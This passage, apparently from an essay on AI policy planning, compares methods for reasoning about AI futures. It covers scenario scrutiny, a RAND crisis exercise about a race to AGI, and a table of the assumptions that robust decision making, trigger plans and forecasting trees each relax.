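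The group gives examples of weaknesses this can expose. A writer who proposes retraining programmes because they helped after earlier waves of automation has to explain why AI can't also do the displaced workers' new jobs. A plan to "beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the winner does with a one-year lead. Legal liability for AI companies might discourage some risky products but have no effect on a company deciding whether to switch off a system it doesn't trust when a rival is two months behind.

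The group also realised that its plan for the United States and China to agree to pause AI development required verification technology, much of which didn't exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology, and this changed what it thought governments should do first.

For the charter, the writer would have to explain how each of the four conditions for its use came about, from the founders looking for outside advice to their successors keeping the charter. A funder who finds this hard to write should probably lower the charter's score.

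Role-playing exercises can do something similar for decisions in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants favoured a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The exercise identified a belief that drives the decision, but couldn't show whether that belief is true.

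The obvious objection to scenario scrutiny is that it makes people focus on one future even more than end-states do. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that anchoring on a single scenario may be the method's biggest risk. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. It also says that passing the test doesn't by itself make a policy good. For modest proposals, it suggests asking how likely the scenario in which the proposal helps is, and how much the writer had to change the usual story to reach it.

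A reader objected to the assumption that countries follow their incentives, since leaders sometimes act from ego or on a whim. The group allows such exceptions if the writer explains them, but a story about the next fifty years would need many explanations, and the writer would be making up most of them.

### Which assumptions each method keeps

Some of these methods work better together. The grid showed that the institute is weakest in a world where rivals seldom negotiate. Forecasters could start now on short-term questions about how often rivals negotiate, whereas questions about how many powers will exist in 2076 would have to wait. A story about how talks begin, or why they never do, could suggest which questions to ask.

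Each alternative relaxes some of the three assumptions that planning by end-states depends on:

| Method | Calibrated probabilities | Independence | A small set is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust decision making** | Relaxed while searching for failures; needed again if no plan does well everywhere | Relaxed if the model includes the links between uncertainties and the plan's own effects | Relaxed, but only within what the model can generate |
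| **Plans with triggers** | Relaxed at the start; the planner must still judge how reliable each sign is | Mostly kept, since announcing a trigger may change how people behave or what they report | Partly relaxed, if someone notices a future that wasn't on the list |
| **Question clusters and conditional trees** | Kept; forecasters can check the short-term answers but not their link to the end-state | Links between events relaxed; the effect of the planner's choice kept unless the questions ask about it | Mostly kept, because the planner chooses the outcomes first |
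| **Scenario scrutiny** | Relaxed for finding flaws; needed for choosing between plans that pass | Relaxed, because the story has to include reactions to the plan | Kept, and more strictly if the planner writes only one story |
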